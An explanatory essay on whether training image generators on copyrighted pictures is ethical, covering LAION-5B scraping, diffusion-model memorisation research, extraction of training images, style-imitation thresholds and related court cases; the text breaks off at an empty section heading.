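# Is it ethical to train image generators on copyrighted images, and does the number of images matter?

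## The cases to be judged, and what "scale" can mean

An image generator is a computer model that produces new pictures from a written description or a sample picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E made the technology widely known in 2022. Their developers trained them by running a very large number of pictures through a model and adjusting its internal values until it could produce similar ones. Many of the training pictures are under copyright, and developers have usually taken them from the public web without asking the owners. Artists have protested and sued. Defenders of the tools answer that artists also learn from other people's pictures.

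Take the smallest version of the dispute. An illustration student comes across one copyrighted picture, a harbour at night in flat planes of blue with a thin orange outline. The student works out how the artist got the effect and draws other subjects that way from then on. Few people would object. Now put a computer model in the student's place, and several hundred million pictures in the place of one. Plenty of people object to that, but it is hard to tell what they are objecting to, because more than one thing has changed between the two stories. Five cases make it easier to change things a few at a time:

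1. A person learns a style from one picture and works in it.
2. A person learns from thousands of pictures over a career.
3. Someone adapts a finished image generator to a single picture, so that it produces new pictures with that picture's look.
4. Someone adapts a finished image generator to a few dozen works by one living artist.
5. A company trains an image generator on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

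### Where the pictures come from

LAION-5B is a training set whose makers published both the data and the method. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008; a recent snapshot covers about 3 billion pages. They searched the pages' code for pictures with "alt-text", the short description that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind visitor. Each one gave them a picture's address and a ready-made caption. Roughly 300 small rented machines then downloaded the pictures. Each machine processed 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes, so together they processed 12 to 18 million an hour. This kind of automatic collection is called scraping.

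The team discarded most of the images it had collected. It dropped very small files, captions of under five characters and redundant images, then ran every remaining pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the better the caption fits. The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 (a perfect match scores 1). This last filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

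No step in that pipeline checked who owned a picture. The team did run a watermark detector, and recorded its score next to each picture's web address so that later users could decide whether to use it.

LAION-5B contains only the web addresses, captions and scores of pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures again. Responsibility is therefore split between those who compiled the set and those who train on it. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the set only for academic research, but Stable Diffusion, which anyone can use, was trained on subsets of it, and the company behind it, Stability AI, was one of LAION's funders. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) notes that one body may compile a training set, another train on it and a third distribute the result. Anyone who objects to case 5 therefore has to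 specify whose act they object to.

### What training and fine-tuning do

The U.S. Copyright Office explains training with a simple example. A company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget and starts with a guess: sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. It compares the predictions with past sales, adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, and ends up with something like 50 × advertising + 7,500. An image generator can have billions of these adjustable numbers, called weights.

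Most of the well-known generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise. The developer's software takes a captioned picture and adds random speckle to it, and the model estimates the speckle. The software compares the estimate with what was actually added, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next picture. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure speckle and a written description and produce a new picture. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) describes the system as treating the speckle as if it were a badly damaged version of the picture the user wants and gradually removing the damage.

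One picture among hundreds of millions normally changes the weights very little. Once training is over, the developer can delete the pictures, because the model runs on the weights alone. Some training pictures can still be recovered almost exactly from the model, which researchers call memorisation. During training, though, the developer's machines make a full copy of every picture, which a student looking at a painting does not do.

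Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new pictures. Often the person doing it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model. The model can already produce harbours, faces and brushstrokes, so the new pictures only have to push it towards one look.

Cases 3 and 4 are harder to judge because a model adapted to one picture has normally been trained on hundreds of millions of others first. Anyone who thinks the original scraping was wrong may think the wrong carries over to the adapter. We can isolate what the single picture adds by supposing a starting model trained on pictures nobody complains about. CommonCanvas, a model described by the U.S. Copyright Office, may come close. Researchers at Cornell trained it on about 70 million pictures under Creative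 Commons licences, the standard terms by which owners allow reuse in advance. They reported that it performed comparably to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% as much data. The student in case 1 had also seen a lifetime of other pictures before the harbour.

### Six quantities under one word

People who argue about scale often mean different things by it. Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use “Fair” for AI (and When Is It “Use”)?*, reconstructs a common defence of AI companies in order to question it. One premise of that defence is about intake, and holds that it makes no moral difference how much material someone takes in, or how fast. The U.S. Copyright Office is concerned with output when it warns of models that "create at superhuman speed and scale". Goetze considers both, contrasting a human artist, who draws on a limited number of works at a time and produces slowly, with a generator,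 which in a sense draws on its whole training set at once and produces fast. A reader could accept the premise about intake and still share the worry about output.

At least six quantities are in play:

- **Pictures used**: how many went into the learning or the training.
- **Pictures per artist**: how many of those came from any one person.
- **Artists affected**: how many people's pictures went in. An illustrator whose work is in no training set may still lose commissions to a generator, but that is a different complaint.
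- **Pictures produced**: how many come out.
- **People using the tool**: how many can now work in the style, or make pictures at all.
- **Speed**: how long one new picture takes.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude. For cases 3 and 4 it leaves out whatever went into the starting model.

| Case | Pictures used | Pictures per artist | Artists affected | Pictures produced | People using it | Time per picture |
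|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person, one picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | what one person can make | 1 | hours to weeks |
| 2. Person, a career | thousands | one to hundreds | hundreds or more | what one person can make | 1 | hours to weeks |
| 3. Model adapted to one picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | no practical limit | one to thousands | seconds |
| 4. Model fine-tuned on one artist | a few dozen | a few dozen | 1 | no practical limit | one to thousands | seconds |
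| 5. Model trained on scraped pictures | hundreds of millions or more | few for most, many for some | a very large number | no practical limit | up to millions | seconds |

The artist with a long career (case 2) has taken in more images than the student (case 1), but output, users and speed are the same in both cases, so comparing the two tests an objection to intake alone.

Between the career artist and the model adapted to one picture (2 to 3), intake falls back to a single picture, while output and speed jump and other people can now use the result. A machine also replaces the person. Someone who starts objecting here can't be objecting to the number of pictures used, but the objection may be to either the output or the machine.

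Going from one picture to a few dozen by the same artist (3 to 4) is the cleanest comparison, because the tool is just as fast and only the amount of that artist's work in it changes.

The next step, from a few dozen pictures to hundreds of millions (4 to 5), increases the total about ten-million-fold and brings in a great many artists instead of one, but sharply reduces each artist's share. Forty works by one painter make up all of a forty-image fine-tuning set, but would be only one in 58 million of LAION-5B's English image-text pairs. Looking at all those English pairs, at one a second without sleeping, would take more than 73 years.

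In practice the quantities tend to rise together, because more training data usually makes a better model, which attracts more users, who make more pictures. But one can be large while another is small. A studio could hire two hundred painters to produce a huge number of works in one illustrator's manner without using a model. A hobbyist could use a model trained on a billion pictures to make three birthday cards at home.

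### Style and expression

Copyright protects expression, which is the particular picture as the artist made it. Style, the recurring look of an artist's work, is generally free for others to use. In the harbour example, the artist's copyright covers the picture of this harbour with these boats in these places, but not the use of flat blue planes with an orange outline. A student could draw a railway station in that style without copying the artist's expression, but redrawing the boats in the same places would copy it.

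U.S. copyright law denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system", and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) concludes that copyright does not cover style as a separate element of a work. It adds the practical reason that an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from particular works. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Office that later artists need freedom to build on existing styles.

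The line between style and protected expression is not sharp. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, whom the U.S. Copyright Office cites as a dissenting voice, argues that some of what people call style is protectable some of the time. The Office accepts that a picture made "in the style of" an artist may infringe if it reproduces protected elements of a particular work. It also took seriously the artists' point that human imitators used to be limited by the time and labour involved. It decided not to recommend a new right in style for now, but left room to revisit that decision.

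For the five cases, the distinction between style and expression mostly helps in judging the pictures produced. It helps less in judging the use of existing pictures, because in cases 3 to 5 somebody has copied whole pictures, including their expression, even if every picture the model produces takes only style.

### Why a legal answer does not settle the moral one

Courts have not yet given a single legal answer. Artists filed the first U.S. copyright class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. The case now proceeds against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, with the next major hearing on 29 September 2027 and no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In England, the picture agency Getty Images failed in 2025 to persuade the High Court that Stability AI had infringed its copyright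 there, and has taken the matter to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A Munich court, however, held in a case about the music generator Suno that training on songs infringed copyright and that the model itself contained copies of them, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports.

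Even if the appeals were over and the courts agreed, some of their reasons would carry no moral weight. According to The Freelance, Getty's case failed partly over whether an English court could deal with acts that took place abroad. The location of the servers matters a great deal to a judge, but it doesn't change an artist's grievance.

Law and morality also differ in cases that have nothing to do with AI. Boyd cites the Open Library, a project of the non-profit Internet Archive that scanned books it owned and lent out the scans. A U.S. court found that this broke copyright law, but Boyd thinks there is a moral case that people are worse off without the service. Conversely, someone who passes off a friend's story idea as their own may not infringe copyright, which doesn't protect ideas, but most people would still think badly of it. Goetze deliberately separates law from ethics, arguing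 for artists' rights on ethical grounds as a step towards changing policy, without claiming that current law already grants them. Legislators can't decide what the law should be by consulting the law they are thinking of changing.

Legal reasoning is still useful, because judges have spent a long time deciding, in real cases, what counts as copying and when a new work harms the market for an old one.

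### The order of the questions

Anyone judging one of the five cases has to answer some questions before others make sense.

1. What does the model keep of the pictures? If it can give one back nearly whole, part of the case is ordinary copying, and arguments about style can wait.
2. If it keeps no copy, can it imitate the artist recognisably, and how many of the artist's works did that take?
3. Is it wrong to imitate a living artist's style at all, whoever does it? An answer of yes would count against the student in case 1 as well.
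4. If a person may learn this way, may a developer train a model on the same pictures?
5. Does the number of pictures matter in itself? Perhaps a million harmless uses add up to nothing worse than one. Perhaps the total can wrong people even though no single use does.
6. What have image generators actually done to artists' work and income?
7. Did anyone ask the owners or pay them, and was that feasible? This comes last because what the owners are due depends on the earlier answers. Nobody needs permission for something that was never theirs to refuse.

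## What a model keeps of one picture and of many

Whether an image generator contains a copy of a picture in its training set depends heavily on how many other pictures it was trained on. A model trained from scratch on one picture can produce only that picture, while a model trained on hundreds of millions can reproduce some of them, though researchers have shown this for only a very small share. Both results follow from the same short piece of mathematics.

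### The best possible denoiser

Diffusion models are "nothing more than image denoisers", as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) put it in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. To a computer, a picture is a long list of brightness values; call it x. In each training step the software draws a list of random numbers of the same length, ε, and mixes the two:

y = αx + σε

The multipliers α and σ set the amount of noise. The noisy picture y is close to the original when α is near 1 and σ is near 0, and almost pure noise when α is near 0 and σ is near 1. The software picks a noise level at random, and the model estimates the noise ε from y. Training reduces the squared error, which is the difference between the estimated and true noise at each pixel, squared and added up.

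Estimating the noise ε amounts to estimating the clean picture x, because subtracting the noise from the noisy picture y gives x.

Suppose now that training went perfectly. Squared error has a useful property: when several answers are possible, the guess with the lowest expected penalty is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 costs 0.25 every time, while guessing 0 costs nothing half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. For a training set of n pictures, x₁ to xₙ, this gives the formula that Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) use in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*:

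D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all n pictures

D(y) is the best estimate of the clean picture, and ‖y − αxᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the noisy input and training picture i, faded to match. The weights w add up to 1, and the closest pictures get the most. (These w are shares in an average and have nothing to do with the model's own weights.)

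As an example of the formula, suppose the training set is two one-pixel pictures, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy value is 0.6, ignoring α. Under heavy noise (σ = 1), black gets a share of 0.475 and white 0.525, so the best estimate is mid-grey. Under light noise (σ = 0.1), white's share is above 0.9999, so the best estimate is white. Generation runs from heavy noise to light, so a perfectly trained model starts with a blend of its whole training set and ends with one picture from it.

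When there is only one training picture, its share of the blend is a number divided by itself, which is 1, so D(y) = x₁ for every y. If a model is trained from scratch on only the harbour at night, the best it can do is return that picture, with the same boats in the same places, whatever speckle it starts from. It can't draw a railway station in flat blue planes, because nothing in its training separated the blue planes from the boats. The student who could draw one had seen stations before, and the finished generator that somebody adapts to one picture in case 3 has already been trained on pictures of them.

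Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) reach the same result in *Memorization to Generalization* by treating generation as a ball rolling downhill. With one stored picture, the landscape has a single valley with that picture at the bottom.

The formula holds for any n, so a perfectly trained model would return copies even if its training set held a hundred million pictures. According to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, the exception is a training set whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which would be too large to exist. Generators do produce new pictures, so real training must stop short of the optimum.

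### From copies to new faces

The clearest demonstration of the change from memorisation to generalisation is in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023). The researchers removed duplicates from a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, then trained denoisers on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images. At each size, they trained two models on sets with no picture in common, then had both generate an image from the same random noise.

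When two models were trained on different sets of up to 100 pictures of faces, each produced near-copies from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000 pictures in each set, the outputs resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, which matched nobody in either training set.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generator only stores and retrieves pictures. The two models shared no training pictures, yet their outputs agreed. Both had learned what faces in general look like, and they could learn that about as well from one batch of 100,000 faces as from another, without needing any particular photograph.

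Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated this agreement but found a limit to it. When they started the models from real faces with only slight noise added, the outputs still looked alike, but the directions in which the two models moved the picture matched only modestly (a similarity of 0.55, where 1 is identical). The finest detail still depended on which 100,000 faces each model was trained on. They also gave a slightly noisy face to a model trained on just ten other pictures, and its output tended to drift towards one of those ten.

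Pham and colleagues found that, at a stage between copying and inventing, a model produces the same pictures again and again even though they are not in its training set. One model trained on shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve.

### What sets the turning point

Research since 2023 has tried to determine when a model stops copying its training pictures and starts producing new ones. This depends partly on the model's size, because a bigger model can store more individual pictures. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained models of four sizes, from about 7 million to 83 million weights, on sets of 10 to 100,000 photographs. For each model size, they estimated a critical number of training pictures. Nearly every output was a copy when the set was far smaller than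 that number, about half were at a quarter of it, and none were just above it. The critical number rose with the size of the model. Using only results from the smaller models, they correctly predicted that their largest model would produce no copies when trained on 250,000 pictures.

Just past the critical number of training pictures, the model's outputs were new but blurry, and they became more realistic only as the training set grew. A large set therefore helps a developer both avoid copies and get better pictures.

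Copying also depends on how long a model trains. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. The models produced good pictures after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps for each picture in the set, so a set ten times as large could take ten times as much training before copies appeared. The delay still grew with the set when they used every picture at every step, so it cannot be explained by the software going over each picture less often in a larger set.

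Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same rule in much larger models, with about half a billion weights. After a fixed amount of training, 1% of the outputs were copies when a model had trained on 16,384 pictures, and up to 100% were copies when it had trained on fewer. They also repeated the face experiment with only 2,048 pictures in each set. The two models produced nearly identical new faces early in training, but later each model's faces grew more like its own training pictures. So a model trained on even a small set can produce new pictures if the developer stops training early enough.

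Favero and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small set of images. So someone who adapts a finished generator to one or a few dozen of an artist's pictures can end up with a tool that reproduces those pictures if they train it for too long, even though the original generator learned from hundreds of millions.

Researchers agree less about why all this happens. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) sort the proposed explanations into three groups: the model is too small to store its training set, training stops or settles before it reaches a solution that copies the training images, or the model's design steers it away from copying.

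The best-known example of the design explanation comes from the Stanford physicists Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli. Many image models process a picture in small patches and treat a patch the same way wherever it is in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli wrote equations that assume only these two properties and involve no training. The equations matched the outputs of trained models with an average accuracy of 90%, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. On this account, novelty comes from combining patches of different training pictures in new arrangements. That gives some support to artists who call the outputs collage, although the equations work best for simple models that process only patches, and the patches can be very small.

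Marion and Wu think large generators rarely copy because, with a large training set, copying takes so long to set in that nobody trains for that long. They consider that question largely settled, but still see what a model learns before that point as an open question. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) still describe it as a mystery when powerful models trained on complex pictures switch from copying to generalizing, and why so little data is enough for them to do so.

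The findings on model size also differ somewhat. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger models produce good pictures sooner but also start copying sooner, so the smallest training set that allows good pictures without copies barely changed with model size, at least over the narrow range they tried. Pai and colleagues found that it clearly rose with model size. The results may differ because one team compared models when their pictures first became good and the other compared them after training.

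None of these experiments used anything close to the training set of a commercial generator. Researchers have had to look for evidence about commercial generators by trying to extract training images from them.

### Getting pictures back out

Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known attempt to recover training pictures, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They suspected that pictures that appear many times in the training set would be the easiest to recover, so they looked for duplicates first. They compared 160 million pictures using CLIP, because comparing them pixel by pixel would have taken far too long. They then picked the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and used their captions as prompts, generating 500 pictures for each caption, or 175 million in all.

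The researchers reasoned that if a model kept producing the same picture from different random noise, it was copying that picture rather than generating a new one. They flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical, then compared the flagged outputs with the training pictures. By a strict measure of distance, 94 were copies. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye brought the total to 109.

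The researchers recovered about one in 3,200 of the pictures they targeted, which were already the most likely to be recoverable. Of the recovered pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the rest were products for sale, logos and posters, while other art and graphics made up about a tenth. About 35% of the recovered pictures carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit reuse.

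The count is a minimum, because a more determined search might find more and because the test was strict. A recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama didn't count, and a copied figure on a new background might not have counted either. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes that most measures of memorisation can miss such partial copies.

Most of the pictures recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. That figure overstates the role of duplication because the team had searched for duplicated pictures, but other tests also linked duplication to copying. The team trained their own models on CIFAR-10, a research set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 training pictures. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, they recovered 986. Most of the copying remained, but they expected removing duplicates to help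 more on large scraped sets, where duplication and copying were more closely associated.

Captions also affect copying. Somepalli (2023), in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, found that duplicating pictures led to copying when their captions were duplicated too, but that duplicating the pictures alone had no such effect or even reduced copying. A model is therefore much more likely to copy a film poster that a thousand sites post under the same title than a photograph that a thousand sites each describe differently.

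A model can also reproduce a picture that has no duplicates in its training set. Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures, a far higher rate than for Stable Diffusion. They then targeted the 500 pictures least like anything else in Imagen's training set and recovered three, each of which appeared there only once. The same approach recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion in 10,000 attempts. They attributed the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller training set, and the later experiments on faces and photographs pointed to the same factors. It isn't settled which unduplicated pictures are most exposed. The ones recovered from Imagen were unusual, but *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports that models favor typical ones.

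Later models also copied training pictures. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered them from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and the closed commercial product Midjourney v4. These models are all old now, and we can't assume their rates of copying apply to current ones, because the rates depend heavily on size, training time and duplicates. Outsiders also have difficulty checking for copying. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier extraction attacks relied on known captions, a searchable training set or similar help. Most artists have neither the captions nor the training set.

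### Bytes per picture

Defenders of image generators often answer the charge of copying by dividing the size of the model by the number of pictures it was trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 890 million weights, which take up 3.56 billion bytes at four bytes each. A common estimate of the training set is 600 million pictures, which works out to about six bytes per picture, or three if each weight is stored in two bytes. Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million pictures, which would raise the figure to 22 bytes at most.

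An uncompressed colour picture at the model's working size, 512 by 512 pixels, takes 786,432 bytes. Six bytes of weights per training picture could record the colour of only two pixels, and even a heavily compressed picture needs thousands of times more. The weights therefore can't hold a usable copy of every training picture, or even of one in a hundred.

The average doesn't show how much the model keeps of any particular picture, because the space may be divided unevenly. A decent compressed copy of a 512-pixel picture takes perhaps 50,000 bytes, so all 109 that Nasr and colleagues recovered would fit into 5.5 million bytes, about 0.15% of the weights. The model could store those and have almost all its capacity left for what pictures have in common.

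It may need even less room than that. A compressed file has to describe a face from scratch, but the weights already contain a lot of information about faces and only have to record how this one differs. Training also favors using more capacity on a picture that appears a hundred times, since getting it right reduces the error a hundred times over. The six-byte average therefore doesn't reassure the owner of such a picture, because the model may have kept much more of it.

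In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided by the High Court in London in November 2025, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights, which people in Britain could download, were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. It had dropped its claim about the training itself. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained the work. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's pictures and never have, although training on those pictures helped to shape them. Getty has appealed. The Munich court in the Suno case took the opposite view of a music generator.

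The two rulings concern different models and different works, and both could be right about the facts. Whether a model contains its training pictures depends on the picture, since 109 can be recovered nearly whole but nobody has managed this for the vast majority.

### How much one picture matters to a new one

Even if no copy of a picture can be recovered from a model, the picture might still shape what the model produces. The direct test is to remove the picture from the training set, train the model again, and see whether it produces a different output from the same random noise. Doing that for every picture would mean training thousands of models. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided this by building each generator out of many separately trained parts, each trained on a different portion of the pictures. To remove a picture,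 they switched off every part that had learned from it.

Kaptur's *Can AI Images Be Traced Back to Their Sources* describes 24 such generators, trained on sets of 256 to 162,770 pictures. For each output, it reports the largest change that removing any one picture could cause. This change was smaller for larger sets. The same pattern appeared in two of the generators when all the works of one artist were removed at a time. Removing the works of Robert Campin, a fifteenth-century painter, from a set of 1,336 artworks markedly changed the picture being tracked, while removing those of Thomas Jones from a set of 50,000 hardly changed the picture tracked in that test.

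Removing one artist may have less effect in a bigger set simply because that artist is a smaller fraction of it. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and always removed one part, about 1% of the total, whatever the size of the set. The effect still shrank as the set grew. They suspect that large sets are highly redundant, so a model can learn from other pictures whatever it would learn from any one.

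Pai and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They measured how much one output reveals about which training set the model was trained on. Once training sets were large enough that models no longer copied pictures, this amount fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training pictures, so ten times as many pictures cut it to about a tenth. The decline stopped at a floor that comes partly from randomness in training.

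Paul Melcher, a picture-licensing veteran who wrote the Kaptur article, points out that commercial generators train on around a billion pictures, thousands of times more than the largest set in the study, so applying the result to them requires a large extrapolation. Removing one file of a famous painting also doesn't remove the painting from the training data, because other people's photographs of it remain. And the generators that Dai and Gifford prompted with text were trained on celebrity faces, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user asks for a living illustrator by name. How many works a model needs before it can answer such a request is a separate question.

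What matters for the moral question is that a developer usually takes less from each picture as the training set grows, in the sense that the model is less able to reproduce the picture and its outputs depend less on having trained on it. A model trained from scratch on one picture takes everything from it, and an adapter trained too long on a few dozen works can come close to that. An illustrator with forty pictures among several hundred million has normally lost very little in this sense, but the developer still copied all forty in full during training, and whether a small share excuses anything is a separate question. Someone who thinks the large generator is worse than the adapter needs a reason other than how much it keeps of each picture.

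The exceptions are mostly pictures that many websites have reposted. Their owners have a stronger complaint than the owner of an obscure picture in the same set, because developers can partly prevent the problem. Nasr and colleagues searched 160 million pictures for near-duplicates to prepare for an academic experiment, and recommended that developers remove near-duplicates before training. A company that could have found and removed them but didn't is responsible for the copies this would have prevented.

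## How many works by one artist are enough to imitate a style

A generator usually needs a few hundred pictures by an artist in its training set to imitate that artist when a user types the name. Adapting a finished generator to the artist takes only a dozen or two, and some tools work from a single picture. These numbers refer to one artist's works, not to the size of the whole training set, in which artists can be very unequally represented. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 213,000 pictures for Van Gogh, 11,000 for Piet Mondrian and 57 for the American painter Robert Goodnough in web-scraped training data.

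### Asking for an artist by name

Verma and colleagues wanted to find the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures from which a model can imitate a style recognisably. Ideally, they would start with a large training set containing none of one painter's works, then make versions with one work added, two works added, and so on. They would train a new generator from scratch on each version, prompt it for a picture in the painter's style, and find the number of works at which the style becomes recognisable. Even if they repeatedly tested the middle of the range and discarded half of it, searching 100,000 possible numbers would take about 17 training runs and cost around $10 million for one painter.

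Instead, they compared many artists in an existing model. For example, they could look at a painter who had about 300 pictures in the training data, since they couldn't see how the model would have treated Van Gogh if it had trained on only 300 of his.

The researchers chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists and, for a parallel study of faces, 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. They searched the training captions for each name, downloaded the matching pictures and used a classifier to discard the irrelevant ones, since only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a name showed that person or style. They then gave the model five prompts for each artist, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name, and generated 200 pictures from each prompt, or 1,000 per artist.

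To score the imitations, they used a separate model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its style. An artist's score was the average similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training pictures most like them. They then ordered the artists by number of training pictures. Scores were around 0.2 for artists with the fewest and rose towards those with the most. They set the threshold at the first point where a change-detection algorithm found a marked shift in the average score.

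The table gives the results for art styles from the study's first version, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), and from the revised version published in a journal in December 2025.

| Model | Pictures in the training data | Classical artists, 2024 | Classical artists, 2025 | Modern artists, 2024 | Modern artists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | not tested | 416 | not tested | 412 |
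| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 112 | 304 | 198 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 112 | 302 | 198 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 185 | 330 | 241 | 292 |

The study's best-known range, 200 to 600 pictures, comes from the 2024 version and covers faces as well as art styles. The revised range is 200 to 700. For art styles alone, the range is 208 to 416.

The largest training set in the table is nearly fifteen times the size of the smallest, yet the revised thresholds stay within a factor of two. For modern artists, the threshold was about one picture in a million in the smallest set and one in 20 million in the largest. These shares are rough because Stable Diffusion's developers trained on filtered subsets. An artist therefore can't rely on the size of a training set to prevent imitation. The removal experiments found that adding billions of other people's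 pictures reduces the effect of any one picture on the output, but a model can still learn to associate an artist's name with a style from a few hundred pictures.

### How far to trust the threshold

Some press coverage took the number too literally. The 2024 figure of 112 images was for classical artists as a group, but PetaPixel's *AI Can Reproduce Popular Artworks When Trained on Just 200 Images* (2024) reported that capturing Van Gogh's brushstrokes might require as few as 112. Verma and colleagues state that their method can't give a threshold for Van Gogh in particular, and he made far more works than any likely threshold.

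The researchers later revised their estimate from 112 pictures to 304 for the same model and category of artist. Between the two versions, they began scoring similarity against the closest ten of an artist's training pictures instead of all of them, and averaging the threshold over 1,000 random subsets of the artists. Even in the revised analysis, the estimate for classical artists typically varied by about 56 pictures from one subset to another. Given both the revision and this variation, the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "a few hundred" pictures.

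The substitute experiment also depends on three assumptions. One is that an image generator would imitate any two artists equally well if it had trained on the same number of pictures by each. To check this, Verma and colleagues compared artists whose picture counts differed by less than ten and found that their scores differed by less than 0.01 on average. But some of the averages are negative, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out, and a style built on one obvious feature could still be much easier to learn than a subtle one.

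Another assumption is that the number of pictures alone explains why artists with more pictures are imitated better. Famous painters might also have better captions, for instance. The researchers came closest to the ideal experiment when they tested this assumption. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten politicians who had become well known only after its release, mixed between 50 and 800 pictures of each into a set of 10,000 random pictures, and trained the model on the whole set once. With 250 pictures, the imitation score reached 0.26. This was the average score for politicians above the threshold of 234 pictures that the researchers had already estimated for that model.

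The agreement is encouraging, although it concerns faces and not styles. The scores also rose gradually, with no sudden jump at the threshold. They were 0.07 with 50 pictures, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.34 with 800. The steepest rise came between 50 and 100, well below the supposed threshold. A generator trained on 150 of an artist's pictures may therefore produce a partial likeness of their style, and whether that counts as imitation depends on how close a likeness has to be.

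The remaining assumption, that a model learns equally from every picture of an artist or person, is probably wrong. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a model 20 times on different random selections of 400 pictures of the same person and got similar scores each time, but random selections that large would hide most differences between individual pictures. Other results in the study suggest that the differences are real. The training data had 706 pictures of the celebrity Cacee Cobb, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly. A model probably learns more from a portfolio of clean, well-labelled illustrations than from the same number of cluttered snapshots of gallery walls.

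The threshold is also measured in image files rather than distinct works. Van Gogh made roughly 2,000 works, so the 213,000 pictures counted for him must include many repeats. An illustrator with only 40 pieces could have several hundred files in a training set if fans and shops repost them, though nobody has tested whether reposts teach a style as well as new works do. A count can also miss pictures captioned with only part of an artist's name. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have only 19 pictures, yet the model imitated him well, which the researchers attribute to another 15,850 captioned simply "Mossa".

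The scores broadly matched the judgments of one art expert. The expert rated generated pictures for 20 artists, half above the threshold and half below, and agreed with the threshold on 19 of them.

Imitation looks less common under a stricter definition. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could identify the right artist among 372, each with at least 100 works on the art website WikiArt. The classifier matched a group of pictures to an artist only if it attributed at least half of them to that artist. With real works, it recognised 89.3% of the artists. When the researchers prompted three popular generators with the artists' names, they judged only about 20% of the artists to be at high risk of having their style copied. Many prolific artists were evidently hard to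 imitate by name alone, though the researchers expected this to change as models improved.

Verma and colleagues tested four models, all from 2022, because outsiders could search their training data. Most companies now keep training data private. Verma and colleagues don't claim their thresholds hold for larger models or other data, so nobody outside the companies knows how many pictures a 2026 generator needs to imitate a style.

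### Adapting a model that has hardly seen any art

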